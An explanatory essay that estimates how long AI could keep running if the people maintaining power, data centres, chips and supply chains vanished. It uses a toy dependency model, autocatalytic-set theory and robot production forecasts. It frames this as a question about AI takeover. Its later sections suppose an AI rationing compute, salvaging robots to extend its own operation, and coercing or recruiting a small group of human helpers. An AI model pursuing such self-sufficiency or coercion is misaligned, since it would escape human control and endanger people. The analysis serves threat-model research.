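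In Spain, the plants that can start without power from the grid are mostly hydroelectric. Endesa's *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* explains that the grid operator asks these plants to start up while it divides the network into small islands. Each plant energises nearby lines and sends power to larger plants. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too many at once would pull the frequency down and black out the island again. Once two islands have matching frequency and voltage, operators can join them.

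Spain and Portugal also had help from their neighbours. A line from France was re-energised 11 minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco followed 20 minutes later. By 15:30, Spain had eight islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, running (Power Peak Digest). But several black-start attempts failed, and no self-starting plant in Portugal succeeded until 16:11. At 22:00, 421 of Spain's 680 substations had power again (Carbon Brief). Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had power in all its transmission substations by 04:00 the next morning and had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

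A black start took most of a day with full staff, little physical damage and working grids next door. AI could take over much of the coordination, but it would have to act quickly because the batteries that power a substation's switches and communications during a blackout typically last several hours to a day. Once they are flat, an AI system can't operate the switches remotely, even with full access to the control system, until a person or robot brings power to the site.

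### Inside the data centre

When the grid fails, batteries run a data centre for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. Operators commonly store enough diesel for one or two days and arrange deliveries for longer outages. AI systems in control of the site could make the stored fuel last longer by shutting down most of the servers. At a tenth of the normal load, two days of fuel might last nearly three weeks.

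Data centres would have much less time if their cooling failed. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per cabinet, and AI cabinets can draw over 100, so they need liquid cooling. If the outdoor cooling failed but pumps kept moving water past the chips, a tonne of water per 100-kilowatt cabinet would warm by 20°C in about 14 minutes. The chips would then slow down or switch off to prevent damage. Data centres have spare pumps and chillers, so one breakdown rarely causes this, but without repairs the spares eventually fail too. Sites that cool by evaporation also need a constant supply of water.

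If power and cooling hold, servers can run for a long time with nobody nearby. Microsoft's Project Natick left 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, sealed in a steel cylinder filled with nitrogen. Six of the 855 servers in the comparison failed, against eight of 135 in a similar group on land. The dry nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things may both have helped. But the cylinder got its electricity from the shore, and its servers drew far less power than today's AI cabinets.

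Data centre technicians replace failed parts, clean optical connectors and fix leaks, but many problems don't need a technician on site. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs for a year and recorded 58 incidents. They cleared 50 with resets and replaced parts in the other eight: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. They had tested the GPUs first and rejected the weak ones, which probably lowered the failure rate.

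In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Hardware faults accounted for 41 percent of the tickets, problems with the building or its environment for 13 percent, and software for 46 percent. They also trained a system to predict four kinds of GPU fault. It caught 80 percent of the overheating cases, typically 23 hours in advance, although over a third of its overheating warnings were false alarms. It did worse on the other kinds of fault. With such warnings, software can move work off a GPU before it fails, but a person still has to repair or replace the GPU.

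Repairing servers can be slow even today. At a cluster of roughly 2,000 accelerators described in *SIGMA* (2025), the main delay was waiting for outside technicians. The cluster's longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July.

### How fast do the chips disappear?

If every working chip has the same chance of failing at any moment, and nobody replaces any, the number left after *t* years is

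*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp(−*λt*)

*N*₀ is the number of chips at the start and *λ* is the yearly failure rate. Half the chips are left after ln 2 / *λ* years. At 9 percent per year, the rate implied by Meta's 2024 training run, that is 0.693 / 0.09, or 7.7 years.

Meta's newer data suggest a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. The 2024 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about 32 percent of the newer interruptions, or roughly 3 percent of GPUs per year. Adding all the faults in a category that includes other GPU errors raises this to about 5 percent. Some of the improvement comes from Meta removing malfunctioning GPUs early, so the chips counted are partly a selected group. As before,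 a fault that interrupts a job doesn't necessarily disable the chip permanently.

The best long-term record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220 had one of two serious kinds of failure. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers over 100,000 GPU-years of operation, so together the two papers imply a failure rate of very roughly 4 percent per year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates at IBM's AI clusters, of 2 to 5 percent per month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

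| Yearly failure rate | Where it comes from | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Titan, and roughly Meta's newer cluster | 82% | 67% | 17 years |
| 9% | Meta's 2024 training run | 64% | 41% | 7.7 years |
| 24% | IBM's lower figure, 2% per month | 30% | 9% | 2.9 years |

The formula assumes that chips fail independently and are no more likely to fail as they age. Titan's history gives reason to doubt both assumptions. Its operators had to rework the GPUs three times, twice to fix the mechanical assembly and once to fix the circuit boards. Without those repairs, Titan might have lost GPUs much faster than the table suggests. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 90 percent of the best-cooled GPUs survived six years, compared with a little over 60 percent of those higher up in the same part of the cabinet, where the air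 was warmer.

Newer chips may also be less reliable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), H100s have memory errors about 3.2 times as often as the older A100s. An AI population that could not get new chips could run its GPUs more slowly to keep them cooler, which would probably make them last longer. No one knows how much longer, since companies have little reason to try this for a decade.

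### Why a cluster fails before its chips do

In most large training runs, thousands of GPUs work in step and exchange results every few seconds. If one fails, they all stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. At a failure rate of 9 percent per year, a single GPU has an even chance of lasting 7.7 years. An Nvidia cabinet of 72 GPUs has an even chance of losing at least one within 39 days. Among 16,384 GPUs, one would fail about every six hours.

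The links between GPUs also fail. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in less than half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size has a failure of some kind every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work only 44 percent of the time.

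They raised this to 80 percent by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group has to restart. The cluster can tolerate frequent failures this way, but it still needs replacements. Cao and colleagues kept 10 percent more GPUs than they needed. At a 9 percent failure rate, those spares would run out in about a year, and the cluster would have to shrink.

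Some faults slow a chip or make it give wrong answers without stopping it. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days. AI could probably do that work, which is mostly comparing records and rerunning calculations.

Running existing models is less demanding than training new ones, because a copy may need only a few GPUs and doesn't depend on the other copies. If power lasted, an unattended AI population would therefore lose its ability to train very large models long before it lost its last working copy. But even small groups of GPUs share switches, coolant pumps and power supplies. If a cabinet's coolant pump fails, all 72 of its GPUs become unusable.

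### Private power stations and repair robots

New AI data centres increasingly have their own power plants. xAI installed gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, and the Stargate site in Abilene planned about 360 megawatts of gas generation. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* counts such plants as part of the AI sector. These plants could keep a data centre running after the public grid failed, but only while gas kept arriving. The turbines also need clean filters and regular inspections, so a private plant mostly replaces dependence on grid crews with dependence on pipeline and turbine crews. Solar farms with batteries would need no fuel but would require much more land and equipment.

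Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, usually run for decades with occasional maintenance, but large power transformers are slow to replace. In mid-2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for one at 128 weeks. If a storm or an attack destroyed several at once, a data centre could lose its grid connection for years, even with every worker available.

Robots have begun to do some of the inspections. National Grid has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to check equipment in a Massachusetts converter station while the power is on and people can't safely enter. Other robots work on live power lines, usually with a crew nearby. For data centres, Microsoft researchers have developed prototype robots that clean and reseat fibre-optic connectors. Robots should also be able to swap a whole server tray for a spare, because newer cabinets connect power and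 coolant automatically. Repairing a cracked pipe behind a wall or a power line that has fallen in a forest is much harder, because every case is different.

A data centre's buffers last from minutes to years, so the long life of its chips matters only if something else keeps the power on.

| What keeps running | For how long | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet after outdoor cooling fails | About 14 minutes with a tonne of water | Calculated |
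| Coal plant without crews | Less than a day | Estimated (National Geographic) |
| Substation controls after a blackout | Several hours to a day | Typical design |
| Data centre on diesel | 1–2 days at full load | Typical design |
| Training run on about 2,000 accelerators | 80 hours at best | Measured (*SIGMA*) |
| Gas plant without crews | Days to weeks | Estimated |
| Hydro plant without crews | Days to weeks | Estimated (The Straight Dope) |
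| Cluster with 10% spare GPUs, at full size | About a year | Calculated from a measured failure rate |
| Sealed servers with outside power | At least 2 years, with under 1% lost | Measured (Project Natick) |
| Small solar site with batteries | Years | Estimated |
| Half of all AI chips, with power and cooling | About 8–17 years | Calculated from measured failure rates |

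## What happens to AI in a model when the people are removed?

A list of buffers can't show when AI would stop, because that depends on which function fails first and which others fail as a result. Working it out requires a network with both arrows and buffers. No published study has run such a network for AI's infrastructure, so the model below is invented, and its round numbers are chosen rather than measured. The AI in the model stops after 33 days, but this is not a forecast.

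### Six functions and six crews

The model divides the infrastructure AI depends on into six functions: power, transport, materials, spare parts, new chips and data centres. The AI runs for as long as the data centres do. Each function needs its own crew and the output of some of the other functions. Losing any one of these inputs eventually stops the function, and the table shows how many days that takes for each input.

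| Function | Days without its crew | Days without its other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 3 | Transport 30, spare parts 365 |
| Transport | 1 | Power 0 |
| Materials | 1 | Power 0 |
| Spare parts | 1 | Power 0, materials 60 |
| New chips | 1 | Power 0, materials 90, spare parts 30 |
| Data centres | 30 | Power 2, new chips 1,500 |

For example, the power stations hold 30 days of fuel, so they stop 30 days after transport does. The data centres have two days of diesel. Mines, factories and vehicles have no backup and stop as soon as the power goes off.

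As in any supply network with stocks, a function stops on the first day that one of its buffers runs out. Finding that day for every function is the same calculation that a satnav uses to find the shortest route. Each arrow corresponds to a road, and its buffer is the road's length. The length of the shortest route from the missing crew to the AI is the number of days until the AI stops.

If the spare-parts crew leaves, for instance, spare-parts production stops on day 1 and chipmaking on day 31. The power stations run out of parts and stop on day 366, which also stops transport and materials. The data centres burn their diesel and stop on day 368. If the power had stayed on, the lack of new chips would have stopped them on day 1,531.

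### Which crew stops the AI soonest?

Repeating the calculation for each crew gives these results:

| Crew removed | Functions that stop | AI stops after |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 6 of 6 | 5 days |
| Data centres | 1 of 6 | 30 days |
| Transport | 6 of 6 | 33 days |
| Spare parts | 6 of 6 | 368 days |
| Materials | 6 of 6 | 428 days |
| New chips | 2 of 6 | 1,501 days |

All six crews are essential, because removing any one of them eventually stops the AI. But the time this takes ranges from five days to four years, a difference that ecologists' usual measure, the number of secondary failures, doesn't capture. Removing any of four crews, including the power and materials crews, brings down all six functions, so these four have the same count. The data-centre crew ranks last by this measure, although only removing the power crew stops the AI sooner.

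Losing chipmaking, AI's best-known chokepoint, takes the longest to shut it down, and the model's figure of 1,501 days is probably too short. The model switches off every data centre on day 1,500 without new chips, whereas real chips would fail a few at a time. At a failure rate of 9 percent per year, the rate implied by Meta's 2024 training run, about 69 percent of them would still be working on that day. A chip embargo would be very effective at stopping AI from growing, but this model only estimates when existing AI would stop.

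### Replacing the crews with robots

Now let robots take over the crews' work, one crew at a time. A function can do without its robots for as long as it could do without its human crew. The robots have needs of their own, however. They last 180 days without spare parts and 730 days without new chips, and they stop at once without power. After each replacement, suppose all the remaining people vanish:

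| Crews replaced so far | AI lasts | Missing crew that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | Power |
| Power | 30 days | Data centres |
| Power, data centres | 33 days | Transport |
| Power, data centres, transport | 186 days | Spare parts |
| All but materials and chips | 246 days | Materials |
| All but chips | 736 days | New chips |
| All six | Indefinitely | None |

In the second-to-last row, robots do everything except make chips. Chipmaking stops on day 1, and the last robots wear out on day 731 for lack of new chips. With no robots left to run them, the power stations stop on day 734. The data centres stop two days later, though their own chips would have lasted twice as long.

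The robots have also made the AI more vulnerable in one respect. When people ran the other five functions, the AI could survive the loss of the chip crew for 1,501 days, but with robots in those jobs it lasts only 736. The equivalent figure for the spare-parts crew falls from 368 days to 186. Human workers don't need replacement chips, while robots do, so a mostly automated economy depends on its chip factories in a new way. (People need food, of course, which the model ignores.)

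The order in which crews are replaced matters more than the number replaced. In the table, the robots always replace the crew whose absence would stop the AI soonest. If they instead replaced the chip crew first and the power crew last, the AI would last only five days, whether they had replaced none of the six crews or five. Knowing that 83 percent of the jobs behind AI are automated would therefore be of almost no help in estimating how long AI could last without people.

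### Loops that keep themselves going

With all six crews replaced, the AI never stops in the model, because no chain of dependencies links it to a missing crew. The functions still depend on one another. Robots need chips, chip factories need power, and power stations need robots. But all of them are running, so none starts a failure. This is closure, a property of the whole loop. A fully automated power station or chip factory doesn't have it alone, since each would stop without the other.

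Chemists who study the origin of life have a precise version of this idea. In 1971, the biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that life may have begun with *autocatalytic sets*, groups of molecules that help make one another. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up, much as a machine tool helps make a part. *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* (Hordijk and Steel, 2018) compares these sets with several other models of minimal life from the 1960s and 1970s, including hypercycles and chemotons.

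Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, gives the exact conditions. Some molecules, called the *food set*, are available from the environment. A group of reactions sustains itself if it meets two conditions:

1. The group's reactions can build all the ingredients they use, step by step, from the food set.
2. Each reaction has at least one catalyst that is either in the food set or something the group can make.

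The procedure for finding such a group starts with all the reactions and works out which molecules they can make from the food set. It then deletes any reaction that lacks an ingredient or a catalyst, and repeats both steps until there is nothing left to delete. The remaining reactions are the largest self-sustaining group in the network. If none remain, the network has no such group. In Hordijk's example of six reactions, this removes one reaction that has no catalyst, then a second whose catalyst came only from the first, and leaves four that sustain each other.

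The same pruning works on the robot model, with sunlight and ore as the food set. If people vanish while chipmaking still needs a human crew, the pruning deletes chipmaking first, then robots, because they need chips, and then everything that robots operate, until nothing remains. If robots also make the chips, the pruning deletes nothing.

Industrial closure is harder than chemical closure because Hordijk's second condition requires only one catalyst per reaction, while a chip factory needs robots, power and spare parts all at once. Chemical systems also start more easily. Hordijk points out that reactions happen slowly even without a catalyst, so if two molecules are each the catalyst for making the other, one will eventually form by chance. People would have to build the first robots and automated factories, because these don't form by chance, and nothing would restart the loop if all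 of it stopped after people had gone.

Hordijk also defines a stricter kind of set that can assemble itself in order, with each reaction using only the food set and the products of earlier reactions. The robot economy doesn't qualify, because it needs robots to make chips and chips to make robots.

The chemical definition and the robot model both leave out quantities, which matter as much as the list of arrows. Suppose each robot works for two years and in that time contributes enough labour to make 0.9 new robots. Every function has all its inputs, so the pruning would delete nothing. Yet the robot population shrinks by a tenth every two years, and after 20 years 35 percent of it is left. If each robot contributed enough labour to make 1.1 new robots, the population after 20 years would be 2.6 times its starting size. Closure in the model is therefore necessary for self-sufficient AI but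 falls well short of proving it.

### Does closure arrive all at once?

In the robot model, the first five replacements only postpone the AI's end, while the last lets it run indefinitely instead of for 736 days. This may be a quirk of such a small network.

Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, found something similar in much larger networks. Their simulated economies begin with ten goods and add new ones by combining up to four existing goods, until there are at least 1,000. Each good also has a small chance of being a catalyst for making any other, as a hammer is for making a table. When that chance was below 0.3 percent, the economies never contained a self-sustaining set, and when it was above 0.6 percent, they almost always did. At a chance of about 0.44 percent, half of the 1,000 simulated economies had one,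 and in about two-thirds of those it covered nearly the whole economy.

When each process in a set of 1,144 production processes was removed in turn, most removals did little further damage, but a few destroyed almost the entire set. Hungary's supply network had a similar pattern, with 32 companies out of more than 91,000 whose failure would be dangerous to the rest.

The links in these model economies are random, and there is only one way to make each good, so the percentages don't apply to real industries. Real industries have alternatives, which should make closure easier to reach and harder to lose. But in industries where nearly every input is essential, closure seems likely to arrive suddenly, as it does in the model.

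A self-sustaining set can contain smaller ones. In *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*, Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012) describe a set of five reactions that splits into two independent sets, one with two reactions and one with three. They also speculate that the whole economy may be an autocatalytic set, with tools and factory machines as its catalysts. In a later simulation by Hordijk and Kauffman, the smallest self-sustaining sets inside a set of 1,101 processes averaged about 412 processes.

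Smaller sets matter for AI because an AI population without people wouldn't have to preserve today's industry. The robot model contains no smaller loop, since robots and data centres both need new chips and only one function makes them. If both could use much simpler chips from an older kind of factory, the most advanced factories and their suppliers would no longer be essential. The AI would be slower, but it would need to replace far fewer crews. Hordijk and colleagues prove that one can efficiently check whether every smaller set needs a particular reaction. A similar check on a real industrial map could distinguish the crews that AI needs to survive from those it needs only to keep its present form.

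### Adding a second supplier

The model assumes that nothing has a substitute. If we add a second power station with its own crew and enough capacity, the AI survives the loss of either crew. But if everyone vanishes, both stations lose their crews and the AI still stops on day 5. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that protections work only if they remain usable under the conditions that caused the first failure.

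Solar panels and batteries at the data centres, assumed to run unattended for 1,000 days, are a better backup. If only the power crew is lost, the AI then stops after 1,002 days instead of five. If everyone vanishes, the AI stops on day 30, 25 days later than it would without the solar plant, because the data centres fail without their own crew. Further investment in power would not delay this.

Modellers can also leave out real dependencies. The crews in the model need nothing, but real workers need food. If every crew stopped work ten days after deliveries ended, losing the transport crew would stop the AI after 16 days instead of 33. Adding an essential input to the model never makes the AI last longer, and adding a substitute never makes it stop sooner. So if the buffers are right, a map that omits some essential inputs but no substitutes gives the longest time the AI could last, but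 real maps probably omit many of both.

The robots would presumably need AI to direct them, and some factories might too. Cen and colleagues record a 2025 agreement between ASML and the AI company Mistral to explore using AI models in ASML's products, research and operations. Adding an arrow from the AI to represent this dependence would not change any of the times in the tables, because a lack of AI can harm the other functions only after the AI has stopped. The dependence would, however, make a restart harder.

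### Merging and splitting nodes

Making chips and making spare parts are both manufacturing, so a modeller might merge them into one node with one crew. Losing that crew would stop the AI after 368 days. The chip engineers would appear four times as urgent as before because they share a node with the people who make parts for power stations.

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, measured this kind of error on Hungarian data. They simulated the same disruptions on a network of 243,399 companies and on a version with one node per industry. Estimates of economic losses from the industry-level version were off by up to 37 percent, because companies in the same industry can have very different suppliers and customers.

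Splitting a node has little effect on the timing but makes closure much harder. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals. If each comes from its own plant with its own crew, the single node "new chips" stands for 500 essential crews. If any one of them were lost, the AI would still take years to stop. But for closure, robots have to replace them all. If they had a 99 percent chance of learning to run each plant, and the chances were independent, they would have only a 0.7 percent chance of learning to run all 500. The chances surely aren't independent, since a robot that can run one chemical plant can probably learn to run others. Even so, a model with only six crews makes closure look much too easy.

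### What if the buffers are wrong?

The AI's end date is the length of the shortest route, so most of the buffers have no effect on it at any given time. If everyone vanishes before any robots arrive, doubling the life of the chips doesn't change the end date, while doubling the diesel supply moves it from day 5 to day 7. If the power stations could run without a crew for 60 days instead of three days, the AI would still stop on day 30 because the data centres had lost their crews.

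The ranking of the crews is more reliable than the dates. Even if every buffer is anywhere from half to double its assumed value, in any combination, the power crew remains the most urgent, followed by the transport and data-centre crews in either order. The spare-parts crew comes fourth, and the materials and chip crews come last, in either order. But if buffers are three times too long or too short, the data-centre crew could become more urgent than the power crew.

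Engineers can handle uncertain delays more carefully with *timed failure propagation graphs*, which show how faults spread through a system such as a spacecraft. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) describes these graphs, in which each arrow has a minimum and a maximum delay. If the power stations last between one and ten days without a crew, and the diesel then lasts between one and three, the AI stops between day 2 and day 13. The graphs can represent both essential and substitutable inputs, because they distinguish faults that spread if any one input fails from those that spread only if all of them do.

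Software can build part of such a graph automatically. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a program that could derive the arrows from a model of the system and a list of possible faults, but not yet the delays. Delays would be the harder part for AI's infrastructure too, because much of the information about stocks and repairs is private.

### Letting the survivors adapt

The model's least realistic feature is that the AI does nothing to prolong its own operation. A capable AI would start rationing immediately. Running the data centres at a tenth of their normal load could keep it going until day 23 instead of day 5.

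The AI could also take parts from idle machines. At the stage where robots have replaced the power, data-centre and transport crews, the AI lasts 186 days if the robots can run for 180 days without new parts. If dismantling some robots lets the rest run for 360 days, the AI lasts 366 days. If it lets them run for 540 days, the AI lasts only 368, because by then the power stations have run out of parts.

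Rationing and salvage make the buffers last longer, but to survive indefinitely, the AI has to replace the missing crews before the buffers run out. If only the chip crew is missing, the robots have until day 731 to learn the work, restart the factories and deliver new chips. If every crew is missing and there are no robots, the AI has five days, or a few weeks with rationing. The same AI could easily succeed in the first case and have almost no chance in the second. Bozzano's graphs allow for this kind of rescue, because an arrow can be switched off while a fault is spreading, which stops the fault from going further along it.

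Adaptation is therefore the main reason to doubt the dates in the robot table. It affects the later rows most, because they leave the most time and robots for adapting. It affects the first row much less.

### What a real version would need

A realistic model would need far more nodes, but several kinds of data would be more valuable than a longer list of companies.

The most important input is how long each function can run without its crew. Plant managers could estimate this in a survey like the one used for the lockdown model by Pichler and colleagues, the published model most similar to this one. Asking about absences of a week, two months and two years would take 327 answers, assuming one crew for each of the 109 stages on Globaia's map. Managers may well misjudge the longer absences, since hardly any of them have experienced one.

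The model needs the same detail about stocks. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* notes that inventory data for each input and each firm could vastly improve models of this kind. Pichler and colleagues also assumed that imports never run short. That is a reasonable simplification for two months of a British lockdown, but it is clearly wrong for chips that cross several borders before they reach a data centre.

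Data on substitutes can change which nodes look critical. In the car-industry simulations by Rolf and colleagues, the shape of the network alone identified 20 of the 50 most damaging suppliers. Adding information on how easily customers could replace each product raised this to 32. For AI, the equivalent data would show who else could do each crew's work, how soon they could start, and whether a robot could do it.

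The six-function model treats each crew as either present or absent, so a real version would also need a rule for crews that lose only some of their members.

Even with all this data, the model would be hard to check. Pichler and colleagues could compare theirs with a real lockdown, but no event has ever removed all the crews that keep AI running. Researchers could test parts of a model on past disruptions, for example by checking whether it reproduces the weeks-long recovery of the Austin chip factories after the 2021 power cuts. But people made the repairs in all those cases, so even a model that passed every test would be least reliable at predicting what happens when nobody is left.

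## How many people would AI still need, and when could it need none?

In the six-function model, robots take over a whole crew's work at once. Real machines usually take over most of a job, while people keep doing the parts that are hard to automate, sometimes for decades. Forecasts differ widely on when machines will do those parts too. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never arrives.

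### Tens of millions of people, or a thousand?

Lee doesn't dispute Cotra's guess that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and a crude check gives a similar number. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If AI accounts for 1 percent of world output, which is a round guess, and its suppliers employ as many people per dollar as everyone else does, it uses the labour of 36 million people. Chip factories probably employ fewer people per dollar than most businesses, which would lower the total. But a power grid that sends only 2 percent of its electricity to data centres still needs a full control-room team to supply them, which would raise it.

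Cotra most wants to know whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because a population of helpers small enough to coerce or recruit would change the takeover scenarios. Suppose that 50 million people do the work today and that the AI population stays the same size. Machines would then have to do the following share of the work:

| People still needed | Share of today's work that machines do |
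|---|---|
| 1 million | 98% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 99.998% |
| 100 | 99.9998% |

Lee expects specialised machines to automate 95 to 99 percent of jobs and companies to keep hiring people for the rest. These numbers leave between 500,000 and 2.5 million people, far more than a thousand.

The location of the remaining work could raise the number further. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to connect fibre-optic cables. If 1 percent of the work is left, it would keep 500,000 people busy. But if it is spread over 300,000 sites that each need someone on call day and night, covering the shifts would take about five people per site, or 1.5 million in all. If every site could wait two weeks for help, travelling teams could each cover many sites, and the number would fall back towards 500,000.

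AI could also make individual workers easier to replace without reducing the number it needs. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he doubts that people would put up with it. He thinks it would still take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra imagines millions of robots assisted by only thousands of people. If AI could talk a novice through repairing a lithography machine, the technicians who service those machines today would no longer be essential, since almost anyone could take their place.

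### Bad hands or bad brains?

Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but most do little useful work. Cotra thinks their software limits them more than their hardware does. If she is right, better AI would make many of them useful almost immediately, and the question would become how many robots AI needs.

Lee thinks robots' bodies aren't good enough either. Robots can dance, which people find hard, but they struggle to pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move in many directions with precise force. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors to record the signals a human hand relies on, so there is little suitable data to train a robot on. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as lidar helps self-driving cars whose cameras are worse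 than human eyes.

Tesla has both problems with Optimus, its humanoid robot. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the robots' hands are fragile and that the robots working in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors a month later that the robots' AI, mechanical design and reliability all still needed work. Musk agreed that the hand was the main hardware issue. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and they don't heal as skin does.

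When a robot can't do a job, having a skilled person control it remotely can help show whether its body or its software is the problem. If the person can do the job through the robot's cameras and hands, the body is good enough for that job and the software falls short. If the person fails too, better AI alone may not help.

Robot software is getting more investment. The usual approach is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out movements. *ScaleVLA* (2026) scaled such a model to 552 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a November 2026 release that the company describes as a faster model for general-purpose robotics. Size and speed don't show whether a robot can cope with an unfamiliar workshop. In results reported in 2025, models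 that had passed over 90 percent of a standard set of tasks failed almost completely when a test called LIBERO-PRO changed the objects, positions or instructions, though newer models may well do better.

Lee's other objection is that robots wear out and need repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. His example is a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has seized. Musk raised the same kind of problem, saying that Tesla has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

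Low cost can make up for some of these faults. Lee says that robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. He also says that an AI population needing only a thousand bodies could use robots that break every week and keep repairing them. Wear matters much more when AI needs millions of robots, because repairing them becomes an industry of its own.

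### What humanoid robots did in 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report that put the country's shipments above 40,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

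Far fewer of them do ordinary work. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports IDC's estimate that about 70 percent of those 25,000 went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. About 30 percent, or some 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from 16 percent in 2025. Real-world work is a broad category. According to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), deployments by AgiBot, the largest maker, include more than 300 robots that perform and give tours at a theme park and 100 that guide shoppers in stores.

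The industrial jobs that humanoid robots do are narrow. Agility's Digit robot has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers notes is a small volume for a large distribution centre. At another customer's sites, it moved about 25,000 with roughly 98 percent accuracy. If people had to fix the other 2 percent, they would have stepped in about 500 times. Figure's humanoids loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for BMW over 11 months. A Chinese maker of robots for clothing factories said its prototype worked at 20 to 30 percent of human efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). At a demonstration, the robot took ten seconds to put a piece of cloth on a table.

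By contrast, a record of more than five million industrial robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most are arms or other machines built for specific tasks, which fits Lee's view that a simple machine with a person bringing it parts is usually cheaper than a humanoid. The consultancy Gartner expects purpose-built wheeled robots to do better than humanoids in busy warehouses for now. It predicts that fewer than 20 companies will put humanoids into production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

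Forecasts of robot output have recently been too low, however. Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's humanoid robot shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Even the new estimate looks low if the higher counts for the first half of the year are right.

### From thousands of robots to millions

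Suppose humanoid robots' hands and software improve enough for them to do most manual work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly factories could increase robot production if this happened at the end of 2027 and funding were unlimited. They assume that people still run everything, and they mostly leave out the possibility of robots helping to build robots.

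Manufacturers made an estimated 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. This trend may be a poor guide to future output, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. The need for new factories would slow the expansion, since each takes six to nine months to build in China at best and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are *reducers*, precision gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. Existing factories could supply enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought any. More dexterous hands need more of these gears, so demand per robot could triple if most makers adopted hands as complex as Tesla's.

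Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. Even with the urgency of the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing.

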